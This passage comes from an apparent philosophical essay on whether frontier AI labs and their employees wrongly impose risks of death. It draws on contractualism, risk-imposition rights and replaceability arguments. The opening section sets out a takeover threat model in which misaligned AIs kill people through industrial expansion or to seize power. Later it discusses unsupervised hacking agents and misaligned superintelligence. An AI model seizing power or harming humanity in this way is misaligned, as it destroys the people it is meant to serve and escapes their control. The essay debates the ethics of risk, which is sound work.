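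Much of this comes from industrial expansion. AIs that cared nothing for people might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for material, killing everyone as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to keep us alive might be enough to save us. The author thinks the AIs are 85% likely to have such a wish and that, if they do, there is a 20% chance it would make no difference, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it saves us. After some adjustments, the author expects industrial expansion to kill 30% of people and gives it a 15% chance of causing extinction.

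AIs might also kill people to win or keep power or, less probably, because they wanted people dead. Adding these dangers brings the chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and all of these numbers are guesses. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that AIs would care about us even a little at no more than 10–15%. On that view, a takeover would kill nearly everyone. This disagreement can at most double the expected deaths, whereas estimates of the chance of a takeover differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, a lab with a one in 4,000 chance of causing one accounts for a million expected deaths.

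Newport doubts that there will be a takeover. He says the systems that alarm Hubinger are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow subclass of agents that have hacking tools, run on models without their usual guardrails, and operate with few checks and nobody watching for days at a time. He compares them to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. He thinks language models are too uneven and limited to make such agents superintelligent.

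He wants the companies to stop building this kind of agent. He says this would cost them essentially none of their projected revenue, though he gives no figures. But a customer who wants a large program written over a weekend also wants an agent that can work for days unsupervised.

Newport may be able to call the labs reckless even if he thinks they will not kill everyone, depending on the standard by which we judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Judged by all the facts, she ought to prescribe the cure, but judged by her evidence, she ought to prescribe A. We would blame her for prescribing B even if it turned out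 to be the cure. We can also judge her by her beliefs, which may not match her evidence.

If Newport is right about the evidence, a lab whose leaders expect a 10% chance of extinction is taking a terrible risk only given what they believe. Their belief is enough to make them blameworthy, just as a man is blameworthy if he fires at a stranger with a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded. But it doesn't support (1). Someone who shares Newport's view of the technology could run a lab without endangering humanity or believing that she was. His complaint about hacking agents would still apply to her, since he thinks they do real harm.

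### Gross and net expected deaths

Suppose the probability that AI kills everyone is 10% without a certain lab and 9.9% with it, perhaps because other developers adopt the lab's safety research or because it wins customers from more careless companies. Half of that 9.9% risk comes from the lab's own systems. The numbers are invented, but many safety-minded employees hope they work for a lab like this.

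| | Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | 10% | 800 million |
| With the lab, through its own systems | 4.95% | 396 million |
| With the lab, through other developers' systems | 4.95% | 396 million |
| With the lab, in total | 9.9% | 792 million |

The lab accounts for 396 million expected deaths but prevents more, so it saves 8 million expected lives on net. A consequentialist goes by the net figure and therefore wants the lab to exist if nothing else is at stake.

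A constraint on killing cannot depend only on how many deaths an act adds on net. In *The Paralysis Argument*, an arms trader knows that if he refuses to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, the dictator will buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. The sale would add no deaths on net, but it still seems clear that he should refuse.

However, the gross figure includes both people who would have died anyway, because of another developer's AI, and people who would have lived. The example does not specify how many there are of each. If all 396 million would have died anyway, the lab is in the arms trader's position, except that it also saves 8 million people. If half of them would have lived without the lab, then in expectation the lab kills those 198 million people and saves 206 million others. That is more like Rescue, except that the jeep driver would save five people for each one he kills,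 and the lab saves barely more than one. Anyone who thinks the driver must stop should be at least as troubled by the lab.

### A limit on the probability

If premise (2) forbade every risk of killing someone, however small, it would forbid you to drive a friend to the airport. The simplest remedy is a limit on the probability. Perhaps you may act only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%.

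It is hard to say why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a more serious problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. You may shoot a murderer but never an innocent man, and you do not know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose you may shoot as long as the chance of killing an innocent man is below 10%, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. Then you may shoot either of them, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.64%.

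A lab has the same problem with its releases. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and each new model has a 0.05% chance of doing so. Over twenty releases the chance is 1 − 0.9995^20, or almost 1%, nearly ten times the limit. If each release were judged separately, a lab that may not release twenty models on the same day could release them on twenty consecutive days, which is absurd.

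*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the limit by applying it to each possible victim separately. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 6% chance of being an innocent man whom you kill. This doesn't help a lab, because every release endangers the same eight billion people, and each person's chance of death still adds up to almost 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have made the general point that risks to one person can add up.

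Applying the limit instead to everything an agent ever does would lead to paralysis again. The average American motorist has a 1% lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident. Even if she were at fault in only half of such accidents, her chance of causing one would be five times the limit.

A fixed limit also ignores the number of victims, as in the button case. If a lab has a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone, its risk is well below 0.1%, so the limit permits its work despite the million expected deaths. The limit rules out the work of the lab in the table, whose risk is 4.95%. For labs in between, the answer depends on whether we treat their work as one act or as many, and it is hard to believe that this should decide whether the work is permissible.

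### Weighing the reasons

Lazar's method of weighing reasons by probability needs no fixed limit, and it takes both the gross and the net figure into account. Suppose a death that the lab causes counts *w* times as much as a death that it fails to prevent. In the example, the score is −800 million without the lab and −(396*w* + 396) million with it. The lab does better only if *w* is less than 404/396, or about 1.02. If killing is even 3% worse than letting die, the lab should not exist, although it saves 8 million lives on balance.

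More generally, a lab that offers no other benefit passes this test only if

(*w* − 1) × (chance that its own systems kill everyone) < (amount by which it lowers the total chance).

In the example, the total chance falls by 0.1 percentage points. If killing is twice as bad as letting die, the chance that the lab's own systems kill everyone must be below 0.1%. If killing is six times as bad, which is enough to forbid driving on in Rescue, that chance must be below 0.02%.

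The calculation gives full weight to everyone the lab kills, including people who would have died anyway. If half of them would have died anyway, and killing that half is no worse than letting them die, the lab passes as long as *w* is below about 1.04. If all of them would have died anyway, it passes however large *w* is. But by the same reasoning, it is permissible for the arms trader to sell his weapons.

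An absolute constraint can also fit into this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which saving more lives always counts for more, but the total can never exceed 100, while killing one innocent person counts as −1,000. You may then never do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, however many people it would save, but you may run almost a 10% risk of killing one if it saves enough others. If every further victim counts as another −1,000, a lab that might kill eight billion people must keep the probability below about one in 80 billion, whatever good it does, and no lab that takes the danger seriously could promise that.

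*Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* (Lazar 2019) distinguishes weighting reasons by their probabilities in this way from weighting verdicts about whether an act is wrong. An example of the second is the principle that one should minimize expected objective wrongness. A lab does nothing wrong by closing unless it has a duty to provide what it would have built. Without that duty, minimizing expected wrongness requires it to close, however great the benefits would be.

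Some philosophers doubt that any calculation of this kind can capture what is wrong with endangering people. If a lab takes a 5% chance of killing everyone and no one dies, an ordinary expected-value calculation gives that outcome the same value as if there had been no danger. But you might think the lab wronged eight billion people simply by risking their lives.

### A right against risk

Martin Smith (not the Smith who wrote with Jackson) gives a simple example of wrongly exposing someone to a risk of death in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Someone puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the man never learns what happened. No amount of fun for the shooter could justify this, and punishing them would be legitimate. The sleeping man seems to have had a right against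 the risk itself.

Yet making toast also creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, and it doesn't infringe your neighbours' rights. Perhaps people only have a right not to be exposed to risks of death above, say, one in 500,000. A lab with a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone would exceed that threshold about sixty times, so it would infringe the rights of everyone alive.

Smith thinks this restriction fails. If the shooter picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, the risk falls to one in 600,000. His conduct still seems to violate the sleeping man's rights. The restriction also favours spreading risk across many people. Suppose you want to dispose of a toxic chemical. If you dump it in a pond that you share with one neighbour, he has a one in a thousand chance of coming to harm. If you dump it in a river, a million people downstream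 each have a one in a million chance. Nobody downstream faces a risk above the limit, yet there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will come to harm.

Smith takes the river example from McCarthy, who concludes that every risk to others, however small, infringes their rights, but that sufficiently strong reasons can justify the infringement. On this view, a lab infringes the rights of eight billion people, and whether it acts wrongly depends on how strong its reasons are. Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, because wanting toast would be enough to justify infringing one.

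We also still need to explain why playing roulette is so much worse than making toast, and which of the two a lab's work resembles. Robert Nozick suggested that roulette, unlike mining or running trains, has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. By this standard, AI development would be more like mining or running trains. But making toast would be just as acceptable if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and playing roulette on sleeping strangers would still be wrong if it were a tradition.

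McCarthy, following Judith Jarvis Thomson, thinks the difference is that the shooter intends to impose a risk, whereas someone making toast only foresees one. Labs don't intend the danger either. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the game with 100,000 revolvers because somebody has promised him toast if he does. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes what he does any better.

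Smith proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a toaster burns a house down because of a faulty wire, whereas a revolver with a bullet in it can go off without one. A lab looks worse by this standard than by probability alone. If a lab has no plan for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger says of Anthropic, then no special explanation would be needed for a superintelligent system turning out misaligned. The lab would then resemble someone firing the revolver, even if the probability of a catastrophe were low.

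People can waive a right, so consent would remove the problem. A patient with a deadly illness may agree to an operation that could kill her. The lab that lowers the danger from 10% to 9.9% might compare itself to the surgeon, since humanity is already in danger. But a surgeon who operates on a conscious, competent patient without asking wrongs her even if he improves her chances. Surgeons may sometimes operate on unconscious patients, because they cannot ask and can reasonably assume the patient would agree. Asking eight billion people individually would be hard, but they are conscious, and many have governments that could speak for them.

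Drivers don't get consent from every pedestrian they put at risk. Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes a weaker condition than consent: you may expose someone to a risk only if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic more or less satisfies this condition, since public laws govern it and most of the people it endangers also benefit from it. A lab satisfies it only if the public has some real say in how much risk the lab takes and the people at risk can expect to gain.

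Compensation is another common way to make risky activities acceptable. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) supports Yunmeng Cai's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable level. An airline can do this for a farmer who loses an arm to falling debris, but a lab cannot do it for people it has killed, and after an AI takeover it would have nothing left to pay the survivors with. The lab could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk, in proportion to the probability of harm. But if losing an arm calls for a million dollars, someone with a one in a million chance of losing one would receive a dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured farmer that he is owed only that dollar.

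### What a lab could justify to each person

Endörfer's argument belongs to a debate within contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what we can justify to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only for personal reasons, and may not add their objections together. So we may not kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his objection is stronger than any one of theirs. This view seems to support premise (2), which also denies that a sum of benefits can justify the risk.

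Contractualists disagree about how to apply the test to risk. Ex ante contractualists judge an objection by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists judge it by what happens to the people who turn out to be worst off. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris. Each of them has only a weak objection ex ante, but somebody will almost certainly be severely injured, and ex post that person's objection is stronger than any passenger's. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to forbid flying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism, Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante view or to a mixture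 of the two. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is a leading defence of the ex ante view.

Surprisingly, the ex post view may be more lenient to a frontier lab than to an airline. Endörfer argues that an ex post contractualist need only count a harm at its full size if it is foreseeable, meaning that the probability of at least one person suffering it is close to one. Debris from aircraft is almost bound to hit someone. But a lab with a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone has a 7,999 in 8,000 chance of killing nobody. An ex post contractualist may then discount the harm by its improbability, and ends up reasoning much as an ex ante contractualist does.

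It would be odd if a danger became easier to justify because it threatened everyone at once. Endörfer also says that, in the simplest case, a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a one in *n* chance of suffering it. By that test, extinction is foreseeable even if its probability is only one in eight billion. The two tests give different answers when everybody lives or dies together, and it is not clear which one an ex post contractualist should keep.

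A lab can defend its work more easily under ex ante contractualism, because it can argue that the work improves everyone's prospects. This seems to be true in the invented example, where the lab lowers each person's chance of dying from 10% to 9.9%. The lab's work would also fall under Unruh's exception for acts that raise nobody's risk of harm.

But this assumes that the other labs will carry on. Scanlon's test applies to principles for the general regulation of behaviour, so a principle forbidding dangerous AI development would apply to every lab. Even the best lab puts each of us in much more danger than we would face if nobody built such systems. A lab can rightly reply that contractualists also need principles for situations where others don't comply. But the lab must then actually be lowering the danger, which is much harder to establish than that its competitors are careless.

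### The benefits of AI and the people who refuse them

Labs usually also justify the risk by saying that AI may cure diseases. Suppose that advanced AI would halve everyone's chance of dying from causes other than AI over the next ten years, and that the alternative is to build none in that time. A man of seventy might have a 30% chance of dying without it. If developing AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, his chance of dying falls to 23.5%, and he should welcome its development. A girl of ten might have a 0.2% chance of dying without it, which rises to about 10.1% if it is developed. She could also wait twenty years for the same cures, when AI might be safer, but he probably could not.

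So a lab that imposes a 10% risk of death cannot claim to improve everyone's prospects, unless people face most of that risk anyway. The claim is much more plausible if the risk is one in 8,000. The girl's chance of dying would then fall to about 0.11%, and she would have little reason to object. Ex ante contractualism can therefore permit a lab with a million expected deaths and forbid one with several hundred million.

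Some people would refuse the gamble even at low odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel or the rest of modern life. Even before any debris falls, he can object that he bears a risk and gets nothing for it. His way of life is reasonable and well thought out, so dismissing him as eccentric would be disrespectful. A better reply is that he too benefits from living in a society where people can pursue their own goals, even when this imposes small risks on others.

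That reply is much less convincing for AI. A Jeb who wants no cures from AI can say that extinction would end his way of life along with everyone else's, and that a society can be free without permitting anything so dangerous. His objection defeats the appeal to medicine but not the claim to lower the danger, because someone who wants nothing from AI still has reason to prefer a 9.9% chance of being killed by it to a 10% chance.

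Other people would accept the cures but are more cautious than the labs. Lara Buchak argues that when we make a risky choice for someone and know their attitude to risk, we should follow it. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be even more cautious on other people's behalf than they are themselves. On either view, a lab must not rely on its founders' appetite for risk when it decides for people who are more cautious.

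### Kamm's ambulances

Exposing people to a risk of death may be wrong even if it improves everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow an example from Frances Kamm in which an ambulance has an on-board AI that will run over a pedestrian to save a larger number of patients on board. If everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but using it still seems wrong.

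A defender of ex ante justification might say that the town is only using a machine to do what it could not let a human driver do. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the purchase would be just as wrong if the law required all vehicles to drive themselves and the town had chosen this ambulance for its efficiency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another pair of Kamm's cases. In one, a town lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the other, it forbids drivers to brake for an identifiable pedestrian when the delay would kill five patients. Many people would allow the speeding but not the ban on braking. They seem to think better prospects of survival can justify a policy, but not running over a particular person whom the driver could still spare.

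Cases like these lead some contractualists to combine the ex ante and ex post perspectives. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, a lab would have to answer for the risk it imposed even if the catastrophe never came. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, instead rejects the ex ante view altogether, because he thinks it has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept.

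A risk of extinction is easier to justify by people's prospects than the ambulance is. The pedestrian can complain that the town sacrificed her for the patients, whereas if an AI kills everyone, nobody has died so that others could live. This difference does not help the labs justify the risk of disasters that leave survivors, which account for about half of the deaths Redwood Research expects from a takeover, or of the lesser harms Newport fears.

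A lab that trains a model without knowing whether it will be dangerous is much like the town that lets its ambulances speed. If the lab then finds strong evidence that the model is dangerous and continues anyway to avoid falling behind, it is more like the driver who sees the pedestrian and does not brake. By then everyone's prospects are also worse, so even an ex ante contractualist should want the lab to stop.

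## Whether one employee makes a difference

A lab can endanger billions of people even when it is unclear how much any one employee adds to the danger. A consequentialist judges a job there by comparing the world in which she takes it with the world in which she does not. She counts everything that differs between them, including the work she would otherwise have done and whatever she would donate from her salary. Harm that would happen either way doesn't affect her decision, because it is the same in both worlds.

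According to premises (3) and (4), employees take part in the lab's wrongdoing, and it is wrong to do so. For a consequentialist, complicity matters only through its effects. A respected scientist who joins a lab may make it look more responsible than it is, or make it easier for the next scientist to join. If her joining changes nothing, a consequentialist has no objection to it.

An employee's work can also have a different effect from the lab as a whole. Even if a lab does more good than harm, as Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does, one of its engineers can make it more dangerous. Someone can also do good within a harmful institution, as a conscientious guard does by making a bad prison less cruel.

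### An equal share of the deaths

In the invented example, a lab lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9.9%, while its own systems account for 396 million expected deaths. Suppose it employs 5,000 people. If we divide the deaths equally, each employee, from the canteen cook to the chief scientist, is responsible for 79,200, an appalling number to accept for a salary. But the lab also saves 8 million lives on balance, so by the same division, each employee has saved 1,600 people.

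In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it is a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, who can be raised on a lift if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to do it. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. You should save the ten, because the four will save the miners without you. If you counted equal shares, you would join the four, because your share of the hundred lives would be twenty rather than ten, and the ten people would die needlessly.

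Equal shares can also understate the difference you make. Suppose only three others are available, so all the miners die if you leave, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share is now twenty-five miners. If you go by that number, you will leave, and fifty more people will die than if you had stayed.

Parfit proposes instead that the act that benefits people most is the one that results in people benefiting most, whoever else helps to bring that about. On this view, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, although only a hundred people were in danger. Parfit sees no problem in this, because each rescuer does so with the others' help.

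So the differences that individuals make need not add up to the difference they make together. If ten engineers were each indispensable to a dangerous system, each would account for all the danger from it. No employee would account for any of the danger if equally good replacements were available for all 5,000. The figure of 79,200 would be right for a particular person only by luck, and could be far too high or far too low.

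A prospective employee needs to estimate how much her joining would change the total chance of extinction, then multiply that change by the world's eight billion people. If she raises the chance by one in a billion, she causes eight expected deaths. If she lowers it by one in a million, she saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

A small chance of affecting whether humanity survives may still be worth acting on, though some people will dismiss it because almost every employee will turn out to have made no difference. Parfit considers the same objection to voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the benefit that candidate would bring to the average American, which may well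 justify the effort of voting.

His other example is closer to a lab's work. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a component would fail disastrously, they would soon cause a catastrophe, because small risks add up over many components and many days. Small risks add up over a lab's releases in the same way.

### Who would do the job instead

The difference one employee makes depends heavily on whom the lab would otherwise hire. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world. She would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire somebody else, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one extra life a week.

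MacAskill used this to argue that graduates like Sophie would often do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. He applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie refuses to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, someone else will take the job, probably someone who cares less about the climate. There is no reason to expect higher carbon dioxide emissions if she accepts, and they may be lower. Her taking the job then makes nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations.

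Suppose that each extra year before dangerous AI arrives lets researchers lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. An extra year then saves 80 million lives in expectation, and an extra hour about 9,000. An engineer at a frontier lab whose work over several years brings dangerous AI ten hours closer seems to account for about 91,000 expected deaths. But if the runner-up for her job would have brought it nine hours closer, her taking the job adds only one hour, or about 9,000 expected deaths.

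Nine tenths of the harm would have happened without the employee, because someone else would have taken the job, but she still causes about 9,000 expected deaths. Very few people do enough good in their careers to make up for that. So a consequentialist can condemn the job even though someone else would have done nearly the same work.

The engineer must also count what people lose by waiting. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would halve that number, an hour's delay means about 3,400 more deaths, and her extra hour does less harm than it seemed to. Hurrying saves lives on balance if an extra year would lower the chance of extinction by less than about 0.4 percentage points. This comparison leaves out future generations. A consequentialist who counts them will usually think that a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a long wait.

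Making one lab faster is not always bad. The lab in the example lowers the danger partly by winning customers from more careless companies, and an engineer who improves its products may help it win them. But she may also push those companies to hurry. Whether her work makes extinction more or less likely depends on which effect is larger, and outsiders will find that hard to judge.

### Where the others would have worked

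Comparing the employee with the runner-up is still too simple, because the runner-up would otherwise be doing other work. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, Todd (2012) argues that one refusal sets off a chain of replacements. If the runner-up leaves a post at another lab, that lab will look for someone to fill it.

Suppose an engineer would have brought dangerous AI eight hours closer in his old job at a rival lab. Suppose also that the rival would replace him with a bank employee who would bring it seven hours closer. The engineer would otherwise teach mathematics.

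| | Engineer | Runner-up | Banker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | 10 hours | 8 hours (at the rival) | 0 | 18 hours |
| She refuses | 0 | 9 hours (at the lab) | 7 hours (at the rival) | 16 hours |
| She refuses, and the rival finds nobody | 0 | 9 hours (at the lab) | 0 | 9 hours |

If the banker joins the rival, the engineer adds two hours by taking the job, twice what the simple comparison suggested. If the rival cannot fill the post, she adds nine hours, or about 82,000 expected deaths, almost as much as if nobody had been available to replace her. If she declines, the lab may fill her place within a week, but the gap then appears at another company, where she is unlikely to notice it.

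The chain of effects can also count in favour of taking the job. If the engineer takes it, the runner-up might study AI safety at a university instead. And if the engineer would otherwise join a more reckless lab, she may do less harm at this one.

The scarcer good researchers are, the more often posts stay empty. If there are plenty, each refusal brings in someone nearly as good from outside the field, but if there are few, a refusal slows work somewhere. Pay is a rough guide to scarcity, since a lab that offers one candidate many times what would attract the runner-up evidently doesn't think the two are interchangeable.

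The career advisers who did most to popularize replaceability later became more cautious about it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable in it, and that relying on replaceability would require a much more detailed analysis, such as the one the organisation had done for doctors. The article also suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

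The most talented engineers, whom labs most want to hire, can least plausibly say that someone else would do the job just as well. The same is true of the most talented safety researchers, but for them being hard to replace is a reason to take the job. If a gifted researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million more than her replacement would, she saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

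### Lending a good name, or refusing to

The excuse that someone else will do it long predates AI. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in 1975, considers a scientist offered work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover finds this argument very hard for a consequentialist to answer. He also notes that it would excuse becoming a hired killer or overseeing a gas chamber, since someone else is always willing to do those too.

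His most promising answer is that the scientist has left out the side effects. A person who turns down weapons research on principle can look for something useful to do instead, whereas the other candidates probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Colleagues who respect the scientist may also think better of weapons research if he joins and worse of it if he refuses. His refusal can make a difference even if anyone who took the job would lend it respectability, because the other candidates, if they failed to get it, would only grumble about the shortage of jobs in science.

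One refusal can also lead to others. Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which every sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. A researcher who declines a job at a frontier lab may make it a little easier for the next one to decline, and the lab may eventually have trouble hiring.

Coxon's resignation had an unusually large effect of this kind, at least on public attention. Few would have listened if he had never worked at a lab. But most resignations get no attention. Glover thinks that side effects will not always be decisive. For an obscure scientist with a large family to support and little hope of other work, the balance may favour taking the job.

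A researcher might instead take the job and do it badly on purpose. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill infers that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral. Glover is less hopeful about a scientist who does just enough work to avoid dismissal. He thinks someone who lies constantly at work may struggle to stay honest elsewhere and may come to despise himself. At a frontier lab, careless work on a powerful system could also cause an accident.

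### What 5,000 people do together

Even if each employee is replaceable, nobody would build frontier AI if everyone who could build it refused. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem this poses for consequentialists. The results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet what any one person does seems to make no difference, whatever the others do.

One employee's work sometimes seems to make no difference only because each person's contribution is small. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return, feeling guilty, and each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover infers that when a harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes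 a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth, even if it is too small for anyone to notice.

Each bandit's share of the harm is also the difference he makes, since every bean he takes leaves one fewer in the bowl. This is not the equal division that Parfit rejects, though it may look like it. Similarly, if each engineer brings dangerous AI an hour nearer, five thousand engineers bring it about seven months nearer, and none of them can excuse herself by saying that an hour is so little.

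Replaceability is a separate issue. If a hundred and first bandit were waiting to take whatever the others left, one bandit who stayed home would not save anyone any beans.

One can still estimate the probability that the excuse is true. Suppose the lab has 1,000 equally good applicants in reserve. The first 1,000 refusals change nothing, but every refusal after that leaves a post empty. An engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance that at least 1,000 others will refuse should count 1% of the harm done in her post as her own. If the post brings dangerous AI ten hours nearer, that is about 900 expected deaths. But if she is almost certain that the reserve will last, this gives her almost no reason to refuse.

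Parfit thinks the acts of a group can be wrong even when no member makes a difference. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He thinks any plausible moral theory should accept this, including consequentialism.

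It is unclear which group an AI engineer belongs to. The 5,000 employees in the example do not together make anyone's prospects worse, since the chance of extinction would be slightly higher, at 10%, if they had all stayed away. But the employees of all the labs together do, because there would be no such danger if none of them had done the work. Parfit says that the group responsible for a harm is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. If the lab would carry on even after its rivals had stopped, every such group includes the lab's own staff. On this reading, the staff belong to a group that endangers everyone, although they make the danger slightly smaller.

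A careful lab might defend itself with another of Parfit's cases. X has tricked you into drinking a poison that will kill you painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill you at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that X alone is your murderer. The lab might say that its rivals are like X and that it is like Y. But Parfit relies on the fact that Y would not have killed you if X had not poisoned you. The lab can therefore use this defence only if it would stop building dangerous systems once its rivals did. An employee should want to know whether it would, and a promise to stop is weak evidence while the rivals carry on, because the lab does not yet have to keep it.

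Parfit also thinks it is not always enough to do whatever is best given what everyone else is doing. A consequentialist should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and if she could persuade the group to do so, she ought to. This matters to the employees who signed the July 2026 petition for means to slow AI development. An engineer who could help bring about such a slowdown might do far more good by organising her colleagues than by quietly resigning or quietly staying in her job.

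### What if everyone did that?

Act consequentialists judge an act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialists judge it by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule against building machines that their builders think might kill everyone would be an excellent one for everybody to follow. So a rule consequentialist may forbid a job that an act consequentialist would allow because someone else would take it.

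The two views may be closer than this suggests. Glover reports David Lyons's argument that the result of everyone doing the same thing depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But one could also ask what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such work whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise do it. This more exact question tends to give the same answer as asking about one scientist's act alone.

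One can avoid that result by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, but then the rule may do great damage. In Glover's example, a country disarms because it would be best if every country did, and its armed rivals then destroy it. If only the careful labs obey a rule against dangerous AI, the careless ones will build it.

A rule consequentialist has good reason to reject some exceptions that would be harmless in theory. Almost any developer can claim to obey a rule that forbids dangerous work unless someone worse would do it. People with high salaries and interesting work are also poor judges of whether their replacements would be worse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's essay, describes a version of this worry, which is that people who believed they could do bad things whenever it made no difference would talk themselves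 into terrible behaviour. A consequentialist might therefore want to keep that belief secret even if it is true, which would be hard to do while using it to recruit engineers.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known objection to this way of deciding about a job comes from a story by Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness. In the story, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

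George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will not disappear if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. This zeal alarms the older man and is part of why he wants George to have the job. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

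A utilitarian will think George should obviously take the job, because his family and the people the weapons might one day kill would be better off. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He also objects that the utilitarian reaches it too easily, by leaving out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what his rival would do if George refused as he is for what he does himself.

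Williams objects that opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life, and utilitarians ask him to set it aside because of what another man happens to want. Williams says that this alienates George from his own actions and attacks his integrity in the most literal sense. A utilitarian might also count George's misery in the laboratory against taking the job, but Williams's objection does not rely on this. If taking the job is best, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a strict utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

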